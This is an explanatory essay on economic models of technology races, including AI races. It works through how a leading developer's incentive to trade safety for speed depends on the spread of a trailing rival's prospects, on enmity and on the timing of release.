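# How a leader in a technology race should respond to a trailing rival with uncertain prospects

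## Leads, spreads and safety margins: the basic ideas

In a technology race, firms, laboratories or states compete to develop the same technology, and the first to succeed gets most of the reward. Economists have modelled patent races since the late 1970s. In more recent models, the technology itself can cause a disaster, and competitors can move faster by skimping on safety.

Trailing rivals can differ in how predictable they are. Suppose a leader faces two. One runs a conventional programme and will probably progress about as planned. The other is erratic, and may solve the problem next month or lose five years to an idea that fails. Averaged over the possible outcomes, the two are equally far behind. Should the leader treat them alike, or does the erratic rival give it more reason to trade safety for speed?

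A leader and a trailing rival are easier to compare when their projects' results are on one scale. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) treat a research project as a random variable, a number that nobody knows until the work ends. This number, the competitor's performance, can represent the quality of the product or how quickly it arrives. The leader is the competitor with the highest expected performance, and the lead is the difference between its expected performance and a trailing rival's. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983) use time instead, so a firm is behind if its expected wait until discovery is longer. They call it leapfrogging when a trailing firm jumps ahead. Both definitions of a leader are based on expectations, so a leader can still lose.

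The spread is how much a rival's possible performance varies around its average. The usual measure is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. A dark horse is a trailing rival with a low average and a large spread.

In an invented example, the leader's performance is certain to be 100 and both rivals average 90, so the lead is 10 in each case. Both rivals' performances follow a bell curve, with a spread of 5 for the steady rival and 20 for the dark horse. Despite their equal averages, the steady rival has about a 2 percent chance of beating the leader, while the dark horse has about a 31 percent chance. The dark horse is also far more likely to flop, with about a 31 percent chance of ending below 80, compared with about 2 percent for the steady rival.

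Leaders are seldom so predictable themselves. Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, gives a rule for sports teams with roughly bell-shaped scores that covers this case too. The favourite's chance of winning rises with

$$Z = \frac{\text{lead}}{\sqrt{\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_R^2}}$$

where $\sigma_L$ and $\sigma_R$ are the spreads of the leader and the rival. If the leader in the example has a spread of 15 of its own, the steady rival wins 26 percent of the time and the dark horse 34 percent. The two rivals now look much more alike, because the leader's own bad luck accounts for a good part of the danger from either.

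### Safety, enmity and disaster

In engineering, a safety factor is extra strength. Builders commonly design bridges to carry two or three times the greatest load they expect, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). In a race, it is more useful to define a competitor's safety margin as the speed or performance it gives up to lower the chance of disaster.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this trade-off, in which teams race to build the first powerful artificial intelligence. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A winning team at safety level 0.8 therefore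 has a one in five chance of causing a disaster.

The model also includes a value for losing. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds safely, the first team gets 1 minus its enmity. Enmity measures how bad a rival's safe victory is for the loser, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). At an enmity of 0.25, a rival's safe success is worth three quarters as much as the team's own. As an example, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) suggest in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that if the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to catch up, while Russia might.

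A disaster in these models is shared, meaning that it harms every competitor, whoever caused it. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised an extreme possibility, that a nuclear bomb might set fire to the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the air. Later work showed that his calculations were flawed, but such a fire would not have stopped at any border. Because the harm is shared, each competitor has less reason to be careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which a catastrophe at any AI laboratory wipes out the stakes of them all, yet each laboratory considers only the harm to its own stake when it decides how fast to go.

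Models differ on whose carelessness creates danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's carelessness matters, so a reckless rival endangers everyone only if it wins. In Gan's model, every laboratory adds to the danger while it races. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) ties the danger to the most advanced firm alone, so a rival just behind it adds nothing. It matters to a leader worried about a dark horse which model is closest to the truth, because the models differ on how a rival that never catches up can harm it.

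An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own strategy. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach one gradually, with each team reducing its safety a little in response to the others and repeating this until further cuts no longer help it. The competitors may not like the result. Two competitors can both prefer a slower race and still have no reason to slow down alone. Fudenberg and Koh begin with a public conversation from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would favour a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

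### Where the spread comes from

A rival's spread can come from luck in its research, from the leader's ignorance, or from the rival's decision to gamble. The leader's options depend on which of these it is, even though the bell curve may look the same in all three cases.

Research luck is the randomness in results that remains when everyone's resources and skill are known. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, describes two laboratories looking for a better superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance. Each must pick a type of ceramic to work on, which will either work or fail. A leader could read the rival's budget, staff list and laboratory notebooks and still not know whether the rival's ceramic will work.

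How much luck matters varies between technologies. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, capture this with a number they call decisiveness, which measures how reliably a small advantage in performance wins the race. In their model the leader's chance of winning is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m \times \text{lead}}}$$

where $m$ is the decisiveness and the lead is net of what each side gives up for safety. Take a lead of 0.2, on a scale where complete safety costs 1. With $m = 1$ the leader wins 55 percent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. With $m = 20$ it wins 98 percent. They expect high decisiveness where a technology improves on an existing one, and low decisiveness where researchers must search a wide space of ideas for one that works.

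Hidden position is uncertainty that exists only because the leader cannot see how far the rival has got. The standard example is the German nuclear programme in the Second World War, whose scientists knew far more about its progress than Washington did. Emery-Xu and colleagues list American uncertainty about that progress as one reason the Manhattan Project favoured speed over safety. They quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

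Chosen risk is the spread a competitor takes on by picking a riskier method. In Skinner's plainest example, a basketball team makes half its two-point shots and a third of its three-point shots, so either kind of shot averages one point per attempt. Over 100 attempts, the team averages 100 points either way, but the spread is 10 points if it shoots only twos and about 14 if it shoots only threes. A team that expects to lose should prefer the threes. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, found conditions under which research competitors follow the same pattern, with the leader choosing the safe technology and the trailing rival the risky one.

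Of the three, hidden position is the one the leader can reduce by learning more about the rival, whether through spying, inspection or the rival's own publications. Knowing the rival's method helps less with chosen risk, because the leader learns how wide the spread is but not how the gamble will turn out. With research luck, the result stays uncertain even if the leader knows everything about the rival. A National Academies report on seismic hazard similarly distinguishes "epistemic" uncertainty, which comes from incomplete knowledge and may shrink as data accumulate, from "aleatory" uncertainty, which belongs to the random process itself.

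The two labels make the line look firmer than it is. Whether a ceramic superconducts is a fixed fact, and a leader can learn it by testing the ceramic in its own laboratory. An uncertainty that a spy would treat as luck may therefore be ignorance that an experimenter can remove. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a review of how machine-learning researchers use the two terms, reports the view of the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen that modellers choose where to draw the line, and do so to show which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

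Real spreads usually combine more than one kind of uncertainty. Suppose the dark horse's spread of 20 combines a hidden position with a spread of 16 and independent research luck with a spread of 12 (the squares add, and 256 + 144 = 400). A perfect spy would reveal the hidden position and cut the total spread from 20 to 12. The spy's report would also move the average, perhaps down to 74 or up to 106. If the average rose to 106, the supposed leader was behind all along.

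### Two meanings of "risky"

A laboratory can take a risk by betting on an unusual research method or by skipping its tests. If the method fails, the laboratory loses the race and nobody else is worse off. Skipping tests may help it win, but what it has built could then harm everyone.

Both uses of the word "risk" are accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy begins its list of technical meanings with an unwanted event that may or may not occur, which fits the skipped tests. It also describes how economists have called the investment with the larger standard deviation the riskier one since work on investment portfolios in the 1950s. A later refinement, the mean-preserving spread, moves probability from the middle of a distribution to its tails without changing the average, and this is the change that turns the steady rival into the dark horse.

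The literature on races inherited both senses of risk. When Dasgupta and Maskin ask whether competition leads to "excessively risky research projects", they mean projects whose results vary too much. Armstrong and colleagues use the word to mean a disaster. Managers seem to mean other things. March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, concluded that executives take risks, but through processes somewhat different from those in decision theory. Christoffersen and colleagues (2023), in *What is risk to managers*, still found no agreed definition, and found several studies in which variance did not match what people perceive as risk.

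A rival that rushes out a method nobody understands raises both kinds of risk, because it widens its own spread and endangers others. But a patient, well-tested attempt at a long-shot idea raises only the first, and a conventional programme that drops its safety checks may raise only the second. A competitor also has more reason to be careful when it alone would bear the harm than when others would share it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants could take risky steps that sped up their progress, and the danger that built up fell only on the participant who took them.

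### The case for hurrying

The intuitive claim about dark horses is that such a rival might leap ahead at any time, so the leader must hurry. People in real races have reasoned similarly. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, scientists in both the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme cited the rival's potential to catch up as a reason to put performance before safety. Gan cites an objection from inside the AI industry that a laboratory which slows its research may lose commercial leadership. Spread is not part of either argument, but a rival with a large spread looks like the sort of rival both arguments are about. The claim needs three premises to justify giving up safety.

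The leap has to be both likely enough and soon enough. A 31 percent chance of overtaking the leader gives no date. The words "at any time" add timing in the form of a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the rival finishes now, given that it has not finished yet. Gan uses the same kind of rate for catastrophes, and the arithmetic is the same. A steady rate of 1 percent a month comes to about 11 percent over a year. With a steady rate, the rival has the same chance of finishing in each month that it is still racing. If its project must first pass through several long stages, the rate starts near zero and climbs.

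Extra speed helps the leader only when the rival would otherwise have finished narrowly ahead. If the rival's idea fails, the leader wins at its old pace, and if the idea puts the rival far enough ahead, a slightly faster leader still loses. The pressure to cut safety measures how much the extra speed helps. It is the proportional gain in the leader's chance of winning from giving up a little safety.

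Finally, the rival's victory has to be bad enough to justify the added danger. Following the payoffs that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, a leader with safety level $s$ and chance of winning $P$ can expect

$$U = sP + (1 - e)\,r\,(1 - P)$$

where $e$ is enmity and $r$ is the rival's safety level. Suppose that cutting $s$ from 0.9 to 0.8 would raise $P$ from 0.7 to 0.8, and that the rival's safety level is 0.8. At enmity 1 the cut just pays, since the leader's expected payoff goes from 0.63 to 0.64. At enmity 0.5 the same cut lowers it from 0.75 to 0.72. The rival's own carelessness can reverse that: if the rival took no precautions at all, its victory would mean certain disaster, and the cut would pay at any level of enmity.

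## How the rival's spread changes the leader's reason to cut safety

The effect of a rival's spread on the leader's safety is easiest to work out when the rival has already chosen its method and safety level and will not change either in response to the leader. The leader can then treat the rival's score as a random number. Research luck and a hidden position enter the calculation in the same way, as long as the leader has to choose before learning either.

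As in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with capability $x$ and safety level $s$ scores $x - s$, so complete safety costs one unit of performance. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that the rival scores less than $y$. The leader wins with probability $F(x-s)$, and its technology then works safely with probability $s$. If the rival's victory is worth nothing to the leader, as at an enmity of 1, the leader can expect

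$$U = s\,F(x-s)$$

Now let the leader cut its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Its victory loses a fraction $\varepsilon/s$ of its value, because the technology is more likely to cause a disaster. But its score rises by $\varepsilon$, which adds $\varepsilon f(x-s)$ to its chance of winning. Here $f$ is the density of the rival's score, meaning the probability per unit of score that the rival lands at that point. In proportion to the chance the leader already had, the gain is $\varepsilon f/F$. The cut pays if this proportional gain exceeds the proportional loss:

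$$\frac{f(x-s)}{F(x-s)} > \frac{1}{s}$$

A leader that starts from full safety has $s = 1$, so it begins to cut only if $f/F$ is above 1. If the ratio is 1.4, cutting safety by 0.01 raises the chance of winning by a relative 1.4 percent and lowers the value of winning by 1 percent.

The ratio $f/F$ is the pressure to cut safety, written as a formula. Giebe and Gürtler (2024), in *Player strength and effort in contests*, use its standard name, the reversed hazard rate. (The ordinary hazard rate, which matters when a leader is choosing a finishing date, divides the density by $1-F$ instead.)

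The density is the numerator because extra speed matters only in a near-tie. The chance of winning is the denominator because lower safety harms the leader only when it wins. A strong favourite therefore risks more by being careless than a competitor that will probably lose. Armstrong and colleagues use the same comparison to solve their model, weighing the extra chance of winning against the extra risk "were the team to win anyway".

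For a bell curve, $f/F$ falls steadily as the leader's score rises, so if a small first cut to safety doesn't benefit the leader, no larger cut will either. Some other distributions lack this property, so for those the leader has to compare large cuts directly.

### A fixed lead and a widening bell curve

Suppose the rival's score follows a bell curve and a fully safe leader is 0.2 ahead on average. That lead is a fifth of the score the leader gives up by being fully safe.

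| Rival's spread | Chance that the rival beats a fully safe leader | Pressure ($f/F$) at full safety | Leader's best safety level | Leader's chance of winning at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | under 0.01% | 0.00 | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.55 | 1 | 98% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 1.44 | 0.95 | 89% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 1.42 | 0.93 | 82% |
| 0.4 | 31% | 1.27 | 0.93 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 0.81 | 1 | 60% |

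As the rival's spread increases down the table, its chance of winning keeps rising, but the pressure on the leader to cut safety rises and then falls. With a spread of 0.05, the rival almost never gets near the leader. With a spread of 0.8, it often wins, but its possible scores lie so far apart that few are close enough ahead of the leader for a small gain in speed to overtake them. In this example, cutting safety benefits the leader only when the spread is between about 0.13 and 0.6.

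The steady rival and the dark horse from the earlier example were both 10 points behind, with spreads of 5 and 20. They fit this table if complete safety lowers the leader's performance by 50 points. The steady rival then has a spread of 0.1 and gives the leader no reason to cut safety, while the dark horse has a spread of 0.4 and justifies a cut to 0.93. This matches the intuition about dark horses. But if complete safety lowered performance by only 20 points, the same lead would be half of that loss, and neither rival would justify a cut, because giving up safety would add little to the leader's performance.

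With a lead $L$ at full safety and a spread $\sigma$, the pressure from a bell-curve rival is

$$\frac{f}{F} = \frac{\phi(L/\sigma)}{\sigma\,\Phi(L/\sigma)}$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. For a fixed lead, the density alone is highest when the spread equals the lead. Since the leader's chance of winning falls as the spread grows, the ratio peaks a little later, at a spread of about 1.2 times the lead. At that point the rival has about a 20 percent chance of beating a fully safe leader, whatever the size of the lead. Widening the spread further makes the rival more likely to win and gives the leader less reason to cut.

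The ratio peaks at about $0.29/L$. So if the rival's scores follow a bell curve and the lead is more than 0.29 of the speed given up for complete safety, a fully safe leader has no reason to start cutting safety, however uncertain the rival's prospects. At a lead of 0.2, the ratio peaks at 1.47 when the spread is about 0.24. The leader cuts safety most at a somewhat larger spread, about 0.32, because when the rival's scores are more spread out, the ratio falls more slowly as the leader speeds up.

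Even where cutting safety helps the leader, the gain may be small. With a spread of 0.3, cutting safety from 1 to 0.93 raises the leader's expected payoff from about 0.748 to 0.759. It also raises the chance that the leader causes a disaster from zero to about 6 percent. The leader still gains on balance because the cut avoids some defeats, which the leader considers as bad as disasters. Someone equally happy with a safe victory by either side gets no such benefit and still bears the risk.

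The rise and fall does not depend on the bell curve. In the formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues use for the chance of winning, $P$, the pressure works out as

$$\frac{f}{F} = m(1-P)$$

or decisiveness times the chance of losing. With a lead of 0.2, a decisiveness of 1 gives a pressure of 0.45, since luck swamps any small gain in performance. A decisiveness of 20 gives 0.36, since the leader has almost won already. In between, a decisiveness of 5 gives 1.34. The peak comes at a spread of about 1.4 times the lead, compared with 1.2 for the bell curve, so the exact multiple depends on the shape.

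### Rivals that are equally likely to win

Considering only each rival's chance of winning, and ignoring the spread, can also mislead a leader. Suppose three rivals trail a fully safe leader by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and each has a spread equal to its gap. All three have a 16 percent chance of winning.

| Lead and spread | Chance that the rival wins by less than 0.05 | Pressure at full safety | Leader's best safety level |
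|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 2.9 | 0.93 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 1.4 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 3% | 0.7 | 1 |

The closest rival gives the leader the strongest reason to cut safety, because more than half of that rival's wins would be narrow. A cut of 0.01 in safety moves the leader ahead by a tenth of the closest rival's spread. Against the most distant rival, the same cut moves the leader ahead by only a fortieth of the spread, and no cut is justified. The best cut raises the leader's expected payoff by nearly 5 points against the closest rival and by less than 1 point against the middle rival.

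A rival that is far behind but has very uncertain prospects may be as likely to win as a steady rival close behind, yet give the leader much less reason to hurry. When the distant rival wins, it tends to win by more than the leader could have made up with a little extra speed.

### What the rival's victory is worth

So far the leader has counted the rival's victory as no better than a disaster. Usually it is worth something. In the payoff that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, it is worth

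$$v = (1-e)\,r$$

to the leader, where $e$ is enmity and $r$ is the rival's safety level. Overtaking the rival now gains the leader only the difference between its own victory and the rival's. A fully safe leader begins to cut only if

$$\frac{f}{F} > \frac{1}{1-v}$$

| Enmity | Rival's safety level | Value of the rival's victory to the leader | Pressure needed before a cut pays |
|---|---|---|---|
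| 1 | any | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no pressure is enough |
| any | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rival with a lead and spread of 0.2 exerts a pressure of 1.44. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader's best response depends on how safe this rival is. If the rival is fully safe, the leader should keep full safety. If the rival's safety level is 0.5, the leader gains by cutting safety, but only to about 0.99. If the rival takes no precautions, the leader's best level is 0.95, the same as at an enmity of 1.

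If enmity is only moderate, the leader may have no reason to cut safety. At a lead of 0.2, no bell-curve rival exerts a pressure above 1.47, so if the rival is fully safe and enmity is below about 0.68, the leader has no reason to cut safety at any spread. More generally, the largest lead at which some bell-curve rival could justify cutting safety shrinks from 0.29 to $0.29(1-v)$.

A careless rival can give the leader a reason to cut safety even without enmity. At an enmity of 0, the leader's payoff is the chance of avoiding a disaster. Suppose the rival is 0.1 behind with a spread of 0.1, and its safety level is 0.5. If the leader cuts its own safety to about 0.98, the total chance of disaster falls from 7.9 to 7.5 percent, because the more dangerous rival wins slightly less often. The argument is sound within the model, but the benefit is small and depends on the leader judging the rival's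 safety correctly.

The leader's reason to cut safety depends on how safe the rival would be in a near-tie, which may differ from how safe it is on average. A rival that could match the leader's score only by skipping its tests would be more dangerous in a near-tie than on average, while one that could do so only through a lucky discovery made with full precautions would be less dangerous.

### The leader's own luck

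The examples so far treat the leader's score as certain. If luck also affects the leader's score, the leader wins when its planned score plus its luck exceeds the rival's score, or equivalently, when the rival's score minus the leader's luck is below the leader's planned score. The same condition for cutting safety then applies, with $f$ and $F$ describing that difference.

*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) applies this kind of model to employees competing for promotion. Each employee's output is effort plus luck, and the employee with the higher output wins. With two competitors, only the distribution of the difference in their luck matters, so a unit of luck counts the same on either side. If their luck follows independent bell curves, the combined spread is the denominator in Skinner's rule for underdogs.

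The leader's own luck can reverse the comparison between the steady rival and the dark horse. In this example, the lead is still 10 points, and complete safety still requires giving up 50.

| Leader's own spread | Rival | Combined spread | Chance that the rival beats a fully safe leader | Pressure | Leader's best safety level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | steady (5) | 5 | 2% | 0.55 | 1 |
| 0 | dark horse (20) | 20 | 31% | 1.27 | 0.93 |
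| 15 | steady (5) | 15.8 | 26% | 1.40 | 0.93 |
| 15 | dark horse (20) | 25 | 34% | 1.12 | 0.96 |

A predictable leader should give up some safety against the dark horse and none against the steady rival. A leader with a spread of 15 points should give up more against the steady rival, even though the dark horse is more likely than the steady rival to win. The pressure to cut safety is greatest when the combined spread is about 12 points, or 1.2 times the lead. The second leader's own spread already exceeds that, so any spread the rival adds weakens the pressure.

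Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler (2022), in *Simple equilibria in general contests*, extend the model to two competitors whose abilities come from different distributions. They show that an equilibrium exists in which both choose the same effort, even if one is stronger or less predictable. Extra effort changes the outcome only where the two would otherwise tie, and the likelihood of a tie is the same for both. Bastani and colleagues call the product of the two densities at the same point the "collision density". With three or more competitors, the result generally fails because each must beat the best of a different set of opponents.

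An employee competing for a promotion bears the burden of effort whether or not the promotion comes, so the density of near-ties alone determines how hard to work. A competitor that cuts safety suffers the consequences only if it wins, so its pressure to cut is the density divided by its chance of winning. When the lead and the combined spread are both 0.2 and both sides are fully safe, each side faces a density of 1.21. The leader has a 0.84 chance of winning, so its pressure is 1.44. The trailing rival has a 0.16 chance, so its pressure is 7.6, and it would have much more reason than the leader to cut safety if it could still adjust it.

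In the standard tournament model, both competitors ease off as the gap in ability widens. Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, found that favourites in professional darts did not ease off, so real leaders may not respond to pressure as the formula implies they should.

### Why variance is the wrong measure

The standard deviation is enough to describe the spread of a bell curve, because the average and standard deviation determine the whole curve. For other shapes, relying on the standard deviation can lead to the opposite of the right conclusion.

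In *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) compare two tournaments with equally able competitors. In one, luck follows a triangular distribution between −1 and 1 that peaks in the middle. In the other, it follows a V-shaped distribution over the same range, with most of the probability near the two ends. The V-shape has three times the variance, yet it leads to the same effort with two or three competitors and to greater effort with four or more.

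With two competitors, the incentive to work harder depends on how often their results nearly coincide. The V-shape consists of the same slices of probability as the triangle in a different order, so two independent draws are just as likely to land close together. Variance measures how far the draws lie from the average, so it can differ between the two shapes without changing the incentive.

Drugov and Ryvkin replace variance with a stricter test. One distribution is more dispersed than another if every two percentiles, such as the 40th and 60th, are at least as far apart as in the other, and some are farther apart. Among equally able competitors, a more dispersed distribution of luck always lowers effort, however many compete and however the prizes are divided. No weaker ranking guarantees this in every such tournament. Doubling the spread of a bell curve passes the test, but many pairs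 of distributions cannot be ranked this way, including any two different ones that cover the same finite range.

When competitors differ in ability, extra luck can increase effort. Effort then depends on the density of the difference in luck at the gap between them. Suppose that extra luck lowers this density around zero without changing the range of possible results. Total probability is always 1, so the density must rise somewhere else, and for some gaps the extra luck increases effort. For bell curves, a slight widening raises effort when the gap is larger than the standard deviation of the difference in luck, and lowers it when the gap is smaller. Drugov and Ryvkin's argument applies to far more distributions than bell curves, and it is the most general reason to doubt that a rival's uncertainty always pushes a leader in the same direction.

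Even when competitors have equal average ability, greater uncertainty about one of them can raise effort. In an example from Bastani and colleagues, the first competitor's ability follows an exponential distribution, in which low values are common and very high ones rare. The second competitor's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. Widening that range to 0 to 2, which keeps the average at 1, raises both competitors' effort from about 0.38 to 0.43. The wider range includes the low abilities that the first competitor is most likely to have, so close contests become more common.

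A dark horse's prospects are often lopsided. Suppose that a rival has a 95 percent chance of staying well behind and a 5 percent chance of a leap that puts it a distance $d$ ahead of a fully safe leader. At enmity 1, a leader that keeps full safety has an expected payoff of 0.95. To beat the leap as well, it has to give up slightly more than $d$ of safety, which makes victory certain but lowers its expected payoff to just under $1-d$. The cut therefore pays only if $d$ is below 0.05, or 5 percent of full safety.

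Two rivals can both average 0.2 behind the leader, even if one might leap 0.03 ahead and the other 0.8 ahead, provided their ordinary positions differ. Against the short leap, the leader gains by giving up 3 points of safety, which leaves it with 0.97 instead of the 0.95 it gets at full safety. Against the long leap, it would have to give up 80 points and would be left with 0.2, so it should keep full safety. The rival's spread is about 0.05 with the short leap and 0.23 with the long one. Assuming a bell curve with these spreads would lead to the opposite advice in both cases, with no cut at 0.05 and nearly the greatest possible pressure to cut at 0.23.

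Checking only a small cut in safety fails here too. The rival never lands exactly level with a fully safe leader, so $f/F$ is zero there, and giving up one point of safety achieves nothing. Giving up three points, however, beats the short leap. A leader facing a rival that either succeeds or fails has to work out how much safety it would need to give up to beat a successful rival.

The leader would also have to know where the rival will land if it leaps ahead. Suppose the 5 percent chance is spread evenly over a band that runs from level with a fully safe leader to 1 unit ahead. The density is then 0.05 and the pressure is about 0.053, far too low to justify a cut. The pressure would exceed 1 only if the band were narrower than about 0.053 units. The fear that the rival might leap some unknown distance ahead is therefore a weak reason to cut safety, even if the 5 percent is right.

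The leader can justify a larger safety cut when the rival is more likely to leap ahead. Suppose the rival has a 30 percent chance of landing 0.2 ahead, and its victory is worth nothing to the leader. Giving up 20 points of safety then raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.7 to almost 0.8. In general, the leader benefits from beating a leap of probability $p$ only if this takes a safety cut smaller than $p(1-v)$, where $v$ is the value of the rival's victory relative to the leader's own. If the rival's victory is worth half as much, the leader should give up at most 15 points to beat a leap with a 30 percent chance, and at most 2.5 points to beat one with a 5 percent chance.

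## Choosing a finishing date when the rival may arrive first

A leader often gives up safety by releasing its technology before it has finished testing, so deciding how much safety to give up means choosing a release date. Each extra month of testing makes the technology safer, but the rival may finish during that month and take the prize.

Let $q(T)$ be the probability that the technology works safely if the leader releases it at date $T$, and let $F(T)$ now stand for the probability that the rival has finished by then. If the rival's victory is worth nothing to the leader, the leader can expect

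$$U = q(T)\,[1 - F(T)]$$

Suppose the leader waits a moment longer. Safety rises at the proportional rate $q'/q$. Meanwhile the rival may finish, at its hazard rate $h = f/(1-F)$, where $f$ is now the density of its finishing date. If it does, the leader loses everything it was waiting to improve. The leader should therefore go on testing while $q'/q$ is above $h$, and release when

$$\frac{q'(T)}{q(T)} = h(T)$$

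Suppose safety after $T$ years of testing is $q(T) = 1 - e^{-T}$, which gives 0.63 after one year, 0.86 after two and 0.95 after three. Suppose also that the rival's hazard rate is one third a year, or about a 2.7 percent chance of arriving each month. After one year, another month of testing raises safety by a relative 4.7 percent, which is more than the 2.7 percent risk, so the leader should wait. After two years, another month adds only 1.2 percent, so the leader has already waited too long.

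This condition corresponds to the $f/F$ condition for choosing a safety level, with $1-F$ in place of $F$ because the leader now wins if the rival finishes later. A larger prize does not change the leader's best finishing date, because doubling the prize doubles both the gain from waiting and the possible loss.

A leader that gets some value $v$ from the rival's victory has less to lose by waiting, and the left side of the rule becomes $q'/(q-v)$. At a hazard rate of one third, a leader that gets nothing from the rival's victory should release after 1.39 years. If the rival's victory is worth half as much as the leader's own safe victory, the leader should wait 2.08 years, which raises safety from 0.75 to 0.875. The examples below keep $v$ at zero, which gives the leader the most reason to hurry.

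### Luck in the rival's timing

A rival that will certainly finish at year 3, and cannot change that date, hardly constrains the leader. The leader can test until just before then and release at a safety level of about 0.95.

Now let the rival finish after three years on average, but with a constant hazard rate of one third a year. A constant rate is the usual assumption in models of innovation, according to Fethke and Birch (1982), in *Rivalry and the Timing of Innovation*. The best release date is

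$$T = \ln\left(1 + \frac{1}{h}\right) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

Safety at that date is 0.75. Even so, the rival has a 37 percent chance of finishing first, and the leader's expected payoff is 0.47, half of what it would get if it knew the rival's date. The randomness in the rival's timing shortens the leader's testing by more than a year and a half.

The hazard rate changes over time when a project has to pass through stages. In the next table, every rival takes three years on average, and those with more stages have more predictable finishing dates.

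| Rival's project | Spread of finishing date (years) | Best release date (years) | Safety at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed date | 0 | just before 3 | 0.95 |
| nine stages averaging four months | 1.0 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| three stages averaging one year | 1.7 | 1.46 | 0.77 |
| one stage averaging three years | 3.0 | 1.39 | 0.75 |

The first year of spread in the rival's possible arrival dates has most of the effect. A leader that can rule out any arrival before year 3 has a great advantage over one that expects the rival in about three years, give or take one. More spread than that makes little difference, because the leader is already releasing well before the average arrival date.

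### A rival that may not be serious

Some rivals announce a programme and never pursue it. Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that the rival is serious and finishes at a hazard rate of 1 a year, and a 0.2 probability that it will never finish. The leader cannot tell whether the rival is serious, but it would notice if the rival finished.

At the start, the hazard rate is 0.8, the chance that the rival is serious times the rate if it is. A leader that treated this rate as constant would release after 0.81 years. But each quiet month suggests that the rival is not serious. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is serious after $t$ quiet years is

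$$\frac{0.8\,e^{-t}}{0.2 + 0.8\,e^{-t}}$$

This falls to 0.71 after six months and to 0.60 after 0.98 years. The proportional gain from testing has also fallen to 0.60 a year by then, so the leader should release at that point.

| Rival | Best release date (years) | Safety at release | Chance that the rival finishes first | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| certain to arrive at year 3 | just before 3 | 0.95 | 0% | 0.95 |
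| constant hazard rate of 1/3 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 37% | 0.47 |
| constant hazard rate of 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 48% | 0.29 |
| serious with probability 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 50% | 0.31 |

The two kinds of uncertainty have opposite effects on the release date here. If luck can make the rival arrive earlier or later than three years, the leader releases at 1.39 years instead of 3. Doubt about whether the rival is serious delays the release from 0.81 years to 0.98.

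Two months is a modest delay, but the delay grows quickly as the leader becomes more doubtful that the rival is serious. If the probability that the rival is serious is one half or less, the safety gained from another month of testing always outweighs the danger of losing, so the leader should never stop testing. A real leader would stop eventually because delay has other drawbacks. A leader that assumed a constant hazard rate of 0.5 would release after 1.10 years.

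The leader would do better if it knew from the start whether the rival was serious than if it had to infer this gradually from the rival's silence. Against a serious rival, it would release after 0.69 years, with an expected payoff of 0.25. With no serious rival, it could test until the technology was almost perfectly safe. Averaged over the two possibilities, its expected payoff would be 0.40, compared with 0.31 when it has to learn from silence.

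### Why the average and the spread do not settle the date

Doubt about the rival's prospects makes the leader release later than it would against a rival whose hazard rate starts at the same level and stays constant. Compared with a rival that has the same average arrival date, doubt can make the leader release either earlier or later. For example, two rivals might both take three years on average, with a spread of about four years.

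- The first is equally likely to be fast, with a constant hazard rate and an average of one year, or slow, with a constant rate and an average of five years. The leader should release after 1.22 years.
- The second has a one in four chance of finishing immediately. Otherwise it has a constant hazard rate and takes four years on average. The leader should release after 1.61 years.

Against a rival with a constant hazard rate and the same average, the best date was 1.39 years, which lies between the best dates for these two rivals. Both are less predictable than that rival, but one gives the leader more reason to hurry and the other gives less, because their hazard rates differ during the second year, when the leader is deciding whether to stop. For the possibly fast rival, the rate is still about 0.42 a year when the leader should release. For the other, it is 0.25, because the risk of a very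 early finish is over before the leader has anything worth releasing.

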